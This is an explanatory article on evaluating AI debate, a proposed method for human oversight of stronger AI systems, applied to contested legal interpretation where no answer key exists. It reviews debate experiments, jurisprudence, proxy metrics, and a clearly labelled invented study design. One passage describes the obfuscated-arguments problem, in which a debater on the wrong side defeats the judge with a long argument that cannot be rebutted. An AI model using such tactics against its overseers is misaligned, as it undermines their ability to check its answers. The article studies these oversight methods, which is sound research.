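# Evaluating AI debates over legal interpretation when there is no answer key

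## Debates about legal meaning and the missing answer key

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, and have mostly tested it on questions with a known right answer, such as what happened in a story or whether a computer program works. Many legal questions have no known right answer. Lawyers argue about what a word in a statute, contract or insurance policy means, and on the hard questions competent lawyers who have read the same materials still disagree. An evaluator who runs an AI debate on such a question gets a verdict but has no answer key, meaning no independent record of correct answers to check it against. The evaluator can only measure proxies, which stand in for correctness.

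### The trampoline dispute

*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), a US federal appeals court opinion, describes a dispute of this kind. A family hired James Snell, who ran a landscaping business in Alabama, to set their above-ground trampoline level with the ground. He dug a pit, laid drainage, built concrete-block retaining walls with a wooden cap, then assembled the trampoline and lowered it in. The project also included pruning trees and laying sod. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and, according to her father's lawsuit, struck her face on the wooden board around it. The father sued the family and later added Snell as a defendant. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only injuries arising from a listed operation, and the only one listed was "Insured performs landscaping". The policy did not define landscaping.

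Does "landscaping" cover installing an in-ground trampoline? The case for "covered" is that landscaping means reshaping land, for looks or for use. One definition Snell offered the court is "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land", and the Oxford dictionary's definition includes changing an area's contours and adding ornamental features. Snell changed the contours, and the family wanted the trampoline sunk partly because it would look better. Limiting the word to plants would exclude walkways and garden lighting, which many people would call landscaping.

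The case for "not covered" starts from Webster's, which defines landscaping by changes to the plant cover. A trampoline is play equipment, and digging a hole for it doesn't make it landscaping, just as digging foundations doesn't make a house landscaping. If every visible change to land counted, garages and swimming pools would count too, and an entry meant to limit what the insurer covers would barely do so.

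Both sides have a reasonable case. Kevin Newsom, a judge who joined Branch's opinion and added one of his own, spent hours on the word and found no single controlling test in the dictionaries. Photographs of the work did not look like landscaping to him, though he could not explain why. He then asked two chatbots. ChatGPT answered yes, while Google's Bard produced a table with a yes for a broad definition and a no for a narrow one, and added that there was no right or wrong answer. The court decided the case on another ground and left the word's meaning open. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) later turned the example into a yes-or-no test question for language models, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses it to show a model reducing a word with several senses to one confident answer.

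### How a debate runs, and why anyone proposed it

An evaluator could put the trampoline question through an AI debate like this:

1. The evaluator gives two AI systems, the debaters, the question, the policy wording and the facts of the job.
2. The evaluator assigns "covered" to one debater and "not covered" to the other.
3. The debaters argue over several rounds, and each can answer what the other wrote in earlier rounds.
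4. A debate judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict: "covered" or "not covered".

The procedure comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), though there the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains only by winning over the judge. In their experiments, they assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, to see whether the honest one won. Nobody can assign those roles in the trampoline debate, because nobody knows which side is right.

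The debate proposal was meant for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. A person who cannot find the right answer, or even recognise it when shown, might still recognise the better of two cases when each side has a strong incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its example is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can ask a second copy of the program for a reply, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. The full justification for the first move is an enormous tree of possible continuations. Two strong players follow one path through that tree, and the result is evidence about the whole tree.

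Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Let H be a judge limited to checks whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question q. Working alone, the judge can solve problems in the class P by computing H(q). With a helper who supplies evidence x, the judge can settle any question of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some evidence passes the check. These questions make up the class NP. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some case x survives every possible reply y. Each further round adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy and treat whether human judges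 are good enough as an open empirical question.

One known way for the hope to fail is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the debater on the wrong side builds an argument so long and complicated that the other debater has no short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes this problem, which earlier researchers had identified.

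Law raises a separate difficulty because the mathematics assumes that the judge can settle the last step. In Go, the judge only has to count the score. The trampoline debate may well end with accurate quotations from two respectable dictionaries, and the judge would have to choose between them, which is the question the debate started with. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) describes a tradition of research that treats legal interpretation as a clash of arguments, each drawn from a different canon, meaning an accepted ground for reading a text one way or another. In the paper's example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and an officer stops a small boy with a bicycle because a bicycle is a vehicle in ordinary language. The boy's side replies that keeping out children's bicycles does not serve the rule's purpose. The boy wins in the paper's diagram because Janeček and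 Sartor rank the argument from purpose above the argument from ordinary language, but lawyers can dispute that ranking too.

### How earlier experiments kept score

Irving and colleagues ran their first test on images of handwritten digits, which the debaters could see but the debate judge, an image classifier, could not. Each debater named a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The classifier identified the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. An image counted as a win only if the honest side beat all nine false digits. Scoring was easy because every image came with a label.

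*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate in written form, mainly with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verbatim quotations from it. Each debate was between a correct and an incorrect answer to a question about the story. The paper introduced consultancy as a comparison, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer and nobody opposes it. The consultant's answer is correct half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference disappeared.

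Besides counting right answers, they scored each judge with a formula:

S = log₂(p*) − 0.05t

Here p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who ends on 80% for the correct answer after two extra rounds scores log₂(0.8) − 0.1, or about −0.42. If the 80% is on the wrong answer, the correct one has only 20%, and the score is log₂(0.2) − 0.1, or about −2.42. If a judge ends the trampoline debate on 80% for "not covered" after two extra rounds, the score is one of those two numbers, but nobody can tell which because p* can't be determined until somebody supplies the correct answer.

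The hidden story also made the debaters experts in these experiments, because they knew something the judge did not. In an earlier experiment, judges could read the story for a short time, and debate did not help them. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Michael and colleagues attributed their different result to longer debates, judges' freedom to ask questions, and a wider gap in knowledge between debaters and judges.

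The debaters, the debate judge and anyone else can read an insurance policy. An evaluator could withhold the wording from the debate judge, but the test would then largely measure whether the debaters quote the right clause. The parties in Snell's case already had the clause and disagreed about what it meant.

Some experiments do let the judge see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a weaker model the whole problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, and added a critic who could agree or disagree with that answer. Compared with hearing from the proposer alone, the critic improved the judge's marking in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. So debate can sometimes help even when no evidence is hidden. But they used programming problems and grid puzzles, which a computer can check, and they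 did not test their hypothesis that the result would carry over to fields without such a check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also relied on statements already known to be true or false in their experiments with 507 human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Michael and colleagues kept a question only if most readers with 45 seconds got it wrong and every reader with unlimited time got it right, so their answer key was what careful readers agreed on. That filter would exclude a contested legal question like the trampoline one, because careful readers disagree about it even with plenty of time. What "correct" could mean for such a question is a separate problem.

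### Consistent and wrong

It is easy to confuse reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, with validity, which is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. A debate judge who always says "not covered", whatever the debaters write, would be perfectly reliable, giving the same verdict every time if the trampoline debate were run a hundred times. But if the policy does cover the trampoline, all hundred verdicts would be wrong.

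Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the judge returns its more frequent verdict in a share s of the runs. The judge's accuracy on that question is s if the more frequent verdict is correct and 1 − s if it is wrong. At s = 0.9, accuracy is either 90% or 10%. At s = 0.5, it is 50% whichever answer is correct. An unreliable judge therefore cannot be right very often, so low reliability is a good reason to distrust a verdict. A highly reliable judge, however, could be right in nearly all runs or in very few.

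An answer key would expose the constant judge on the trampoline question, but that judge could still score well on a badly chosen set of questions. If an insurer had rightly refused to pay in 70 of 100 test disputes, a judge that always answered "not covered" would score 70%. Elasky and colleagues therefore avoided plain accuracy and used a measure that gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers, but this measure also requires an answer key.

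### Four proxies and three claims

Without an answer key, evaluators have four main substitutes. The first is verdict stability, which is the share s above, measured over runs in which the evaluator repeats, rewords or reorders the question without changing anything legally relevant. The second is agreement among judges, which measures whether different debate judges reach the same verdict more often than expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. The third is agreement with the answers of a panel of expert lawyers. The fourth is agreement with held-out rulings, which courts issue after the model's training data ends and after the verdicts are recorded.

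How useful any of these is depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The most ambitious claim is that the verdict is right, for example, that the policy does not cover the trampoline. A more modest claim is that the debate judge is dependable, meaning that the verdict follows from the policy and the arguments and would not change if the debaters spoke in a different order. An evaluator can collect good evidence that the judge is dependable without knowing whether the verdict is right.

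Showing that debate improved on judging without it requires a comparison in which the same judge decides from the policy and the facts alone, and preferably a comparison with consultancy too. Debate may bring no improvement even when the judge is dependable. A judge who says "not covered" in 95 of 100 runs both before and after reading a debate has shown no benefit from it. A change in the verdicts doesn't establish an improvement either. Suppose the judge says "not covered" in 60 of 100 runs from the policy alone and in 95 of 100 after a debate. Stability has risen by 35 percentage points, but accuracy has risen from 60% to 95% if the trampoline is not covered and fallen from 40% to 5% if it is.

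## Choosing questions, comparison conditions and a standard of correctness

An evaluator needs to decide what would make a verdict correct before collecting questions. Suppose a court later rules that a policy like Snell's does not cover a sunken trampoline. If the policy already had one true meaning, the court may have got it wrong, but if the law is simply what courts do, the ruling is correct by definition. Legal philosophers have argued about this for over a century, and an evaluator's choice of proxy for correctness depends on which position they accept.

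### One right answer, several, or whatever the court decides

In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) argues that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. He imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the public and the legislators are divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. As lawyers use the concept, a court has a duty to enforce a contract if it is valid and a duty to refuse if it is not. They have no category in between for contracts that a court may enforce or not as it likes. Dworkin concludes that one of the two answers is true, even if nobody can prove which. Similarly, people are unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes, but they don't conclude that there is no fact of the matter.

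Dworkin argues that a statute can have a definite legal effect even when it uses a vague word like "sacrilegious". A statute's words never fix its effect on their own, he says, because lawyers also apply rules for reading statutes. Under one possible rule, which he mentions but does not recommend, a vague statute changes the law only in cases it indisputably covers, so Tom's contract would be valid. American courts often do something similar with insurance policies, reading an ambiguous term against the insurer that drafted it.

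A harder objection is that competent lawyers can know every relevant fact and still disagree, which suggests that their question has no right answer. According to Dworkin, this follows only if physical facts and facts about what people do and think are the only things that can make a legal claim true. He believes there may also be moral facts, for example that slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks of it. In the kind of legal system he has in mind, the right answer is the one that fits best with the political theory that best justifies the settled law. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, points out that the theory therefore depends on most evaluative questions having right answers, and a reader who doubts that will also doubt Dworkin's reply to the objection.

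If Dworkin is right, the trampoline question has a correct answer, even though nobody has an answer key. A panel of lawyers and a later ruling are both evidence of that answer, and either can be mistaken. If nine lawyers split five to four, at least four of them are wrong, so the lawyers' reasons deserve as much attention as their votes.

H. L. A. Hart took a different view in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). He says general words have an "open texture", meaning that they have both plain and doubtful cases. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but usage doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. There are reasons on both sides, so whoever applies the rule has to make something like a "choice between open alternatives". Lawmakers can't foresee every case, so they haven't fully decided what they want. When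 they banned cars they put quiet ahead of driving, but they never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toys. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but don't remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

Dworkin replies that if the rules of interpretation are vague, their vagueness is one more fact to consider when asking which answer is best. The two disagree about whether a case still has a right answer once usage, purpose and the rules of interpretation have all failed to settle it.

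Hart requires the choice to rest on resemblances to the plain case that a lawyer could defend as relevant and close enough. Some verdicts are therefore wrong, but two opposite verdicts on a contested question can both be permissible. This makes the spread of a panel's answers more useful than its majority. If seven lawyers out of nine say "not covered" but all nine accept "covered" as a respectable reading, both verdicts are permissible. Agreement also matters more to Hart than to Dworkin, because Hart describes plain cases as familiar ones where people generally agree on whether the word applies.

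Holmes offers the simplest standard in *The Path of the Law* (1897), where he defines law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He recommends looking at the law as a bad man would, who ignores principles and only wants to know what will happen to him. He also denies that when court judges disagree, one side must have made a mistake in logic. He thinks their arguments rest on policy judgments that logic can't settle. On this view, a held-out ruling is close to an answer key, a panel of lawyers is useful for forecasting rulings, and the debate judge should give a probability for how the court will rule.

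Holmes defines law as predictions of what courts will do. Hart objects by comparing a court to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's decision is final, but it can still be wrong, as when the scorer records a run though the batsman never moved. Players who call out the score are applying the same rule as the scorer, not predicting what the scorer will write down. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, it would be a different game. Holmes's definition also doesn't help a judge decide a case, because she can't reach a ruling by predicting it. Hart concedes that where a rule is open-textured, people can only predict what courts will do. But a ruling on such a point partly makes the law, so if a debate judge says "covered" in March and a court rules "not covered" in June, the ruling doesn't prove that the March verdict was wrong when the judge gave it.

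The instructions should state the standard of correctness. A sensible judge might answer differently about the same policy when asked "Which answer do the legal materials better support?", "Could a competent court give this answer?" or "How will the appeals court rule?" An evaluator who asks one of these questions and scores the verdicts against another will misread the results. The evaluator should also write the standard down before the first run, or they will be tempted to adopt whichever proxy came out best.

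### Verdicts that hide an ambiguity

A procedure that demands one of two answers can hide the openness that Hart describes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people normally work out a meaning. The paper covers both words with several distinct senses and words with one sense but unclear boundaries. "Landscaping" arguably has both problems. It might mean beautifying land or maintaining it, and even if it means beautifying, it is unclear whether sinking a trampoline into the ground counts.

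*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* challenges an assumption behind much of the criticism of legal chatbots' reliability, that there is one correct answer to find. If that is right, agreement among models can mislead. Every model might answer "covered" because the models resemble one another, making a contested reading look settled. The paper argues this from examples and does not measure how often it happens. It also sets aside the philosophical dispute about whether legal meaning is determinate. Dworkin could reply that the insurer either had to defend Snell or did not, so a court needs a yes or a no.

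Models don't always settle on one reading of an ambiguous rule. Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking whether "No vehicles in the park" includes bicycles. Its answer depended on the rule's purpose. Bicycles were probably included if the aim was to protect pedestrians, but less likely to be included if it was to prevent noise or engine danger. It concluded "Often yes, but not always". An AI debate also presents both readings to the judge, but the ambiguity is lost when the evaluator asks for a single verdict.

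The evaluator can keep the two-way verdict but also ask for a probability and ask whether a competent lawyer could defend the other answer. "Not covered, 60%, and the other answer is defensible" is far more informative than "not covered". Inconsistent verdicts can also be informative. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a content-moderation process in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case. If the results conflict, the system flags the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. Low verdict stability may therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the question is close, and the evaluator needs another source, such as the lawyers' answers, to tell which.

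### Where to find contested questions

Split appellate decisions, in which court judges hearing the same appeal reach opposite conclusions, are the most convenient source of contested questions. The court judges disagreed despite having the same materials, and the majority and dissenting opinions contain serious arguments for each side. One dataset holds 500 such decisions. The evaluator still has to check that each split was over legal interpretation, because court judges also disagree over procedure and what happened. *Snell* would not qualify, since the court never decided what "landscaping" meant.

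For anyone who accepts Holmes's view, the court's holding in a decided case is the answer key. But a model may have read the holding during training and may recognise the case. An evaluator can change the names, places, dates and sums of money, but has to keep any fact that bears on the meaning. Replacing Snell's trampoline with a sunken hot tub would hide the case better, but it would also change the question, because more people would call a hot tub a garden feature.

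Summaries can also decide a question before the debate starts. Here are two accurate descriptions of the same job:

- Snell dug a pit, built block walls in it, assembled a trampoline and lowered it in.
- Snell reshaped part of a garden, laid drainage and sod, pruned the trees and set the family's trampoline level with the lawn.

Two summaries of the same facts can lead a judge to lean in opposite directions, one towards "covered" and the other towards "not covered". The risk is high with split decisions if the evaluator takes the facts from the majority opinion, because its author is explaining a result. It helps to have someone who doesn't know the outcome write the summary from both opinions, then have two lawyers, one arguing for each side, mark whatever they consider unfair. The evaluator can also give competing versions to the judge without any debate. If the verdict changes with the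 version, the summary is influencing a decision that should depend on the debate.

Invented vignettes have no real outcome that a model could have memorised. They also let the evaluator change one fact at a time, for example by asking whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a bicycle, then an electric scooter, then a toy car. But a vignette usually lacks the earlier cases and neighbouring clauses that a lawyer would consult, so it tests ordinary meaning more than legal interpretation. A new vignette may also raise a familiar question. Lawyers have discussed vehicles in parks for decades, and a model's training data probably includes much of what they wrote.

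Vignettes also tend to be too easy, which inflates scores on most of the proxies. Suppose a set contains 100 plain questions and 100 contested ones, with average verdict stability of 98% and 62% respectively. The overall average is 80%, which can seem acceptable but is 18 percentage points away from the average for either group.

To screen their questions for difficulty, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o rate fact-checked claims about COVID-19 against six criteria, including whether the false version was plausible, whether the style gave the answer away and whether reliable sources could verify the claim. They then reviewed the claims by hand and ended up with 121. A legal evaluator can borrow the tests for plausibility and style, but not the test for verification, which needs an answer key. The evaluator could instead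 reverse the filter that Michael and colleagues used and keep the questions on which careful readers with plenty of time still disagree. Unclear facts can also cause disagreement, so the evaluator should ask those readers for their reasons and drop any question where they disagreed only because they understood the story differently.

A model cannot have read the final ruling in a case still pending in a higher court, and many such cases will eventually produce one. But these cases are scarce, and the rulings take time. The parties may settle, or the court may decide on another ground, as in *Snell*. The lower court has usually ruled already, and a debate judge who has seen that opinion may just repeat it. Courts that choose their own cases may also pick unusual ones, so success on pending cases may not carry over to everyday disputes about wording.

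### Three conditions for every question

Each question should go through three conditions with the same judge and the same materials: the judge alone, consultancy and debate.

The judge-alone condition shows what the judge would have decided without assistance. If debate is compared only with this condition, any difference in verdicts could come from the presence of an opponent or from the added analysis, quotations and time to think. Consultancy adds the analysis without the opponent. If consultancy and debate change the verdicts in the same way, the opposition between the debaters has probably contributed little. The comparison is fairest when both have the same number of rounds and texts of similar length.

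On a contested question nobody can assign the consultant to the correct answer half the time, as earlier experiments did. The evaluator can instead run the consultancy twice, once for each answer, and learn something without an answer key. Let c₁ be the share of "covered" verdicts when the consultant argues for "covered", and c₀ the share when the consultant argues for "not covered". Then

pull = c₁ − c₀

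measures how far a single advocate can move the judge. If c₁ is 80% and c₀ is 30%, the pull is 50 percentage points, and the verdict depends heavily on which consultant the judge happened to get. A pull near zero could mean that the judge is independent, or that the judge ignores what the consultant writes.

A person who has read the debate on a question can't go back to deciding that question alone, so the conditions interfere with one another when the judges are human. To avoid this, researchers can assign different people to different conditions or show each person each question only once. A model judge can start every condition with no memory of the others.

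### What the judge thought beforehand

The evaluator should record the judge's answer and confidence level before any argument begins. Otherwise, the final verdict will not show whether the arguments persuaded the judge or the judge already held that view.

Rahman and colleagues did this with people who held opposed beliefs. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 participants, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. In each session, the participant first judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued from reference sources over three rounds of debate or consultancy, and the participant made a final judgment. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

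| Group | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptical group, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. A direct test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was also not significant (p = 0.13), so these results do not establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more.

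The judges' initial answers help explain the mainstream result. Mainstream judges moved from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They changed their answer in either direction in 24.1% of debates and 38.3% of consultancies, so they moved from incorrect to correct in about 15% of sessions under both procedures. Debate therefore corrected mistakes no more often than consultancy did, and its advantage came from talking fewer judges out of a right answer. Across both groups, only 49.3% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

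These results depend on labels from experts who checked the claims against journal articles. Contested legal questions have no such labels, so an evaluator who saw the same 24.1% and 38.3% could not tell how much of either figure came from good changes and how much from bad ones. Debate might also protect correct answers in law, but the same experiment on legal questions could not show whether it does.

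An evaluator without labels can still measure whether debate brings judges with opposed leanings closer together. Suppose 70% of verdicts from people who usually sympathise with policyholders are "covered", compared with 30% from those who usually sympathise with insurers. If debate narrows that to 55% and 45%, the verdict depends less on who is judging, though both groups may have moved away from the better answer. Judges need to complete a short questionnaire on their general leanings and also give an opinion on each question, because neither can substitute for the other. Rahman and colleagues' two groups held opposed views on COVID-19 but began with similar accuracy on the individual claims.

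Judges who record an opinion before the debate may feel committed to it and defend it afterwards. To test for this effect, the evaluator can ask only half the judges for a prior opinion and check whether the two halves differ in their final verdicts. A model judge avoids the problem because its judge-alone verdict, taken from a separate run, can serve as its prior opinion.

### An invented study

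The following study is invented. Nobody has run it, and any figures attached to it serve only to show how the calculations work.

An evaluator collects 200 questions about the meaning of a word or phrase in a statute, contract or insurance policy, each with two possible answers. Of these, 140 come from split appellate decisions, with names, places and dates changed, and 60 come from cases pending in a higher court. For each question, a writer who does not know how any court ruled prepares a packet with the disputed text, the facts and the main legal materials. Two lawyers then check the packet for slant.

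Nine other lawyers separately answer all 200 questions using the same packets, without seeing any debates or verdicts. For each question, they give an answer, a confidence level and an opinion on whether a competent lawyer could defend the opposite answer.

A language model acts as the main debate judge, and other models and people judge some of the questions so that the evaluator can compare them. Two copies of another model are the debaters, and one copy is the consultant. Consultancy and debate both last three rounds. The basic design needs four runs per question, or 800 in total:

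| Condition | What the judge reads | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The packet | 1 |
| Consultancy | The packet and a case for one answer | 2, one for each answer |
| Debate | The packet and an exchange between two debaters | 1 |

In every run the judge decides which answer the legal materials better support, gives a probability and says whether the other answer is defensible. The evaluator does not use the holdings in the 140 decided cases as an answer key, because the models may have been trained on them. For the 60 pending cases, the evaluator dates and stores every verdict before the higher court rules. The evaluator also commits in advance to reporting agreement with the lawyers separately from agreement with the rulings, since a verdict can match one and not the other.

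## Repeating and rephrasing the question

The invented study runs only one debate per question, so it can't show how easily each verdict could have gone the other way. Repeating each debate is the easiest check an evaluator can make, because it requires computing time but no lawyers or court rulings.

### Three ways to repeat a debate

An evaluator can repeat the trampoline debate at three levels, and each lets more things vary than the one before:

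1. Re-judging: the debate judge reads the same transcript again, with no memory of the first reading.
2. Re-debating: the debaters hold a new debate from the same packet, and the judge reads the new transcript.
3. Rewording: the evaluator rewrites the question or the facts without changing their legal meaning, and the debaters and the judge start afresh.

When the same debate is judged again, only the judge can cause a change of verdict. When the debate is run again, the arguments can change too. For example, the debater for "covered" may quote the Oxford dictionary in one debate and omit it in the next. When the question is also reworded, the new phrasing may affect the debaters or the judge.

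An evaluator who only re-debates can't tell an erratic judge from erratic debaters. Suppose half the debates end in "covered". The judge may be tossing a coin over every transcript, or may consistently answer "covered" to half the transcripts and "not covered" to the rest. Let p_d be the share of "covered" verdicts when the judge rereads transcript d many times, and let p be the average of p_d over all transcripts. Then

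p(1 − p) = average of p_d(1 − p_d) + variance of p_d

The left side is the total variation in the verdicts. On the right, the average comes from the judge and the variance comes from differences between the debates. For the coin-tosser, 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the judge who always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. If p_d is 80% for half the transcripts and 20% for the others, the judge contributes 0.16 and the debates contribute 0.09. A different judge might make the verdicts on a given transcript more consistent, but would help little if one debater keeps missing its best argument.

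Judging the same transcript twice only works when the judge is a model. A person remembers the transcript, and giving it to someone else measures agreement among judges rather than the consistency of one judge.

### Counting stable verdicts

If the judge says "covered" in k runs out of n, verdict stability is

s = max(k, n − k) / n

If 14 verdicts go one way and six go the other, s, the share of verdicts giving the more common answer, is 14/20, or 70%. With two possible answers, s can't fall below 50%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) use this measure in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* and call a question unstable for a model if s is below 100%.

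A judge looks more stable than it is when it is tested on only a few runs. A single run always gives a stability of 100%. A judge that decides by tossing a fair coin will average about 69% over five runs and 59% over 20, because chance nearly always puts one answer ahead. Stability figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of runs.

Rare flips are also easy to miss. If the judge gives the less frequent verdict 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no flip in 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After 20 identical verdicts, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the judge gives the other answer at most about 14% of the time.

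In the invented study, the evaluator draws 50 of the 200 questions at random and runs each one 20 times at every level, which takes 2,000 new debates and 3,000 readings by the judge. Average stability is 96% for re-judging, 83% for re-debating and 79% for rewording, so most of the instability comes from the debaters. When the same judge reads the packet alone 20 times, stability is 90%, and it would have stayed there if the judge had ignored the debaters completely. Debate makes the verdicts less stable, which is unsurprising because the judge reads a different text each time.

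### Split appellate cases, asked 20 times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built their 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. They left out very short opinions, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, very long ones, and cases that depended on state law. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. They instructed o1 to change the names, give both sides equal strength and avoid hinting at the result. The researchers used no debaters, but a text with both sides' arguments resembles a very short debate transcript, so asking the same question about it again is close to re-judging a debate.

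The researchers asked three models each question 20 times. Language models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The researchers set it to zero, which should make the answers as repeatable as possible.

| Model | Questions that got both answers in 20 runs | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
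| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried o1 on 50 of the questions, and it gave both answers on 14 (28%). Its temperature is fixed at 1, so some variation was likely. Nobody outside the companies can say for certain why the other models vary at temperature zero. The researchers suggest that the variation comes from tiny rounding differences, which arise when computers add numbers in a different order or when different hardware handles the request.

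Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a quarter as many unstable questions as GPT-4o but matched the courts no better, so an evaluator who chose a judge by stability alone would have picked Claude without getting better agreement with the courts. Gemini was the least stable and agreed with the courts least often, but the evidence for that difference is weaker than the published margins of error imply. Those margins are about one percentage point, which assumes that all 10,000 answers from a model are independent. Most of the 20 answers to each question repeat one another, so the evidence is closer to 500 answers than to 10,000. With 500 answers, the margin is about 4.4 points, and 50% is within range for all three models.

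Agreement close to 50% is also weak evidence of the models' legal ability. The judges split on these cases, and o1 was told to make the two sides equally strong, which may have removed whatever advantage the winning side had. The models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than they agreed with the courts, which is more worrying for an evaluator without an answer key. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may favour one side or that similar training may lead models to similar answers. In either case, several models could give stable verdicts that all lean the same way.

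### Small changes in wording

*Prompting from the bench* (FAccT 2026) tests rewording far more systematically, using 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a minor accident damages a GPS unit in Steve's car, and the question is whether the unit is an "accessory" under his policy. The researchers kept the policy and facts the same and asked for the verdict in nine ways. They asked "yes or no?" and "no or yes?", asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offered lettered options in both orders.

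The test covered 15 models, giving 2,070 pairs of a model and a dispute. The model gave the same verdict under all nine forms in only nine pairs. Five of those pairs involved GPT-4, the strongest model in the set, which also gave the same verdict under eight of the nine forms in another 63 disputes. A few awkward forms therefore caused part of the problem. Four forms produced 67% of the minority verdicts, and one of the four asks whether the model disagrees that the person is not covered, which people find confusing too. Without those four forms, the verdicts were unanimous in 33% of cases, which is still low for questions that differ only in how they ask for the answer.

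Some of the models would have looked excellent in a test that only repeated the question. *Prompting from the bench* compares three of them to stopped clocks because each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked "yes or no?"

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 American English speakers who had judged the same disputes, about 30 people per dispute. GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no form matched their answers best. Its scores accounted for 60% of the variation between disputes in how many people said "covered" (R² = 0.60). With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, those scores predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint and the bath cracks. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered",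 but only 17% of people chose that answer.

Lay readers are a sensible standard for what ordinary people take a word to mean, but a poorer one for a debate judge who has to decide which answer the legal materials better support. Most lay readers don't know, for example, that courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer.

Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, had been more hopeful about models as interpreters. One of their examples was a prenuptial agreement that depended on when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". They asked an OpenAI model which filing counts if a spouse files, withdraws and files again years later. It gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. Those probabilities, though lopsided, come from one wording of one question. Hoffman and Arbel did try 20 machine-written paraphrases in a set of five contract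 disputes. Jonathan Choi later generated 2,000 for each of the five and, according to *Prompting from the bench*, found considerable sensitivity to wording across models and methods. Some of Choi's paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so some of the changes in the models' answers may have been justified.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) disputes the pessimistic reading and argues that models give similar answers across families, settings and prompts, while people disagree with one another much more. It recalculates Choi's data for GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer, while a typical individual was 21 to 23 points away, so the models were about as close to average opinion as a randomly chosen person. A judge who claims to know how most people use a word should do better than that, and agreement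 among models would not bring their answers closer to the average.

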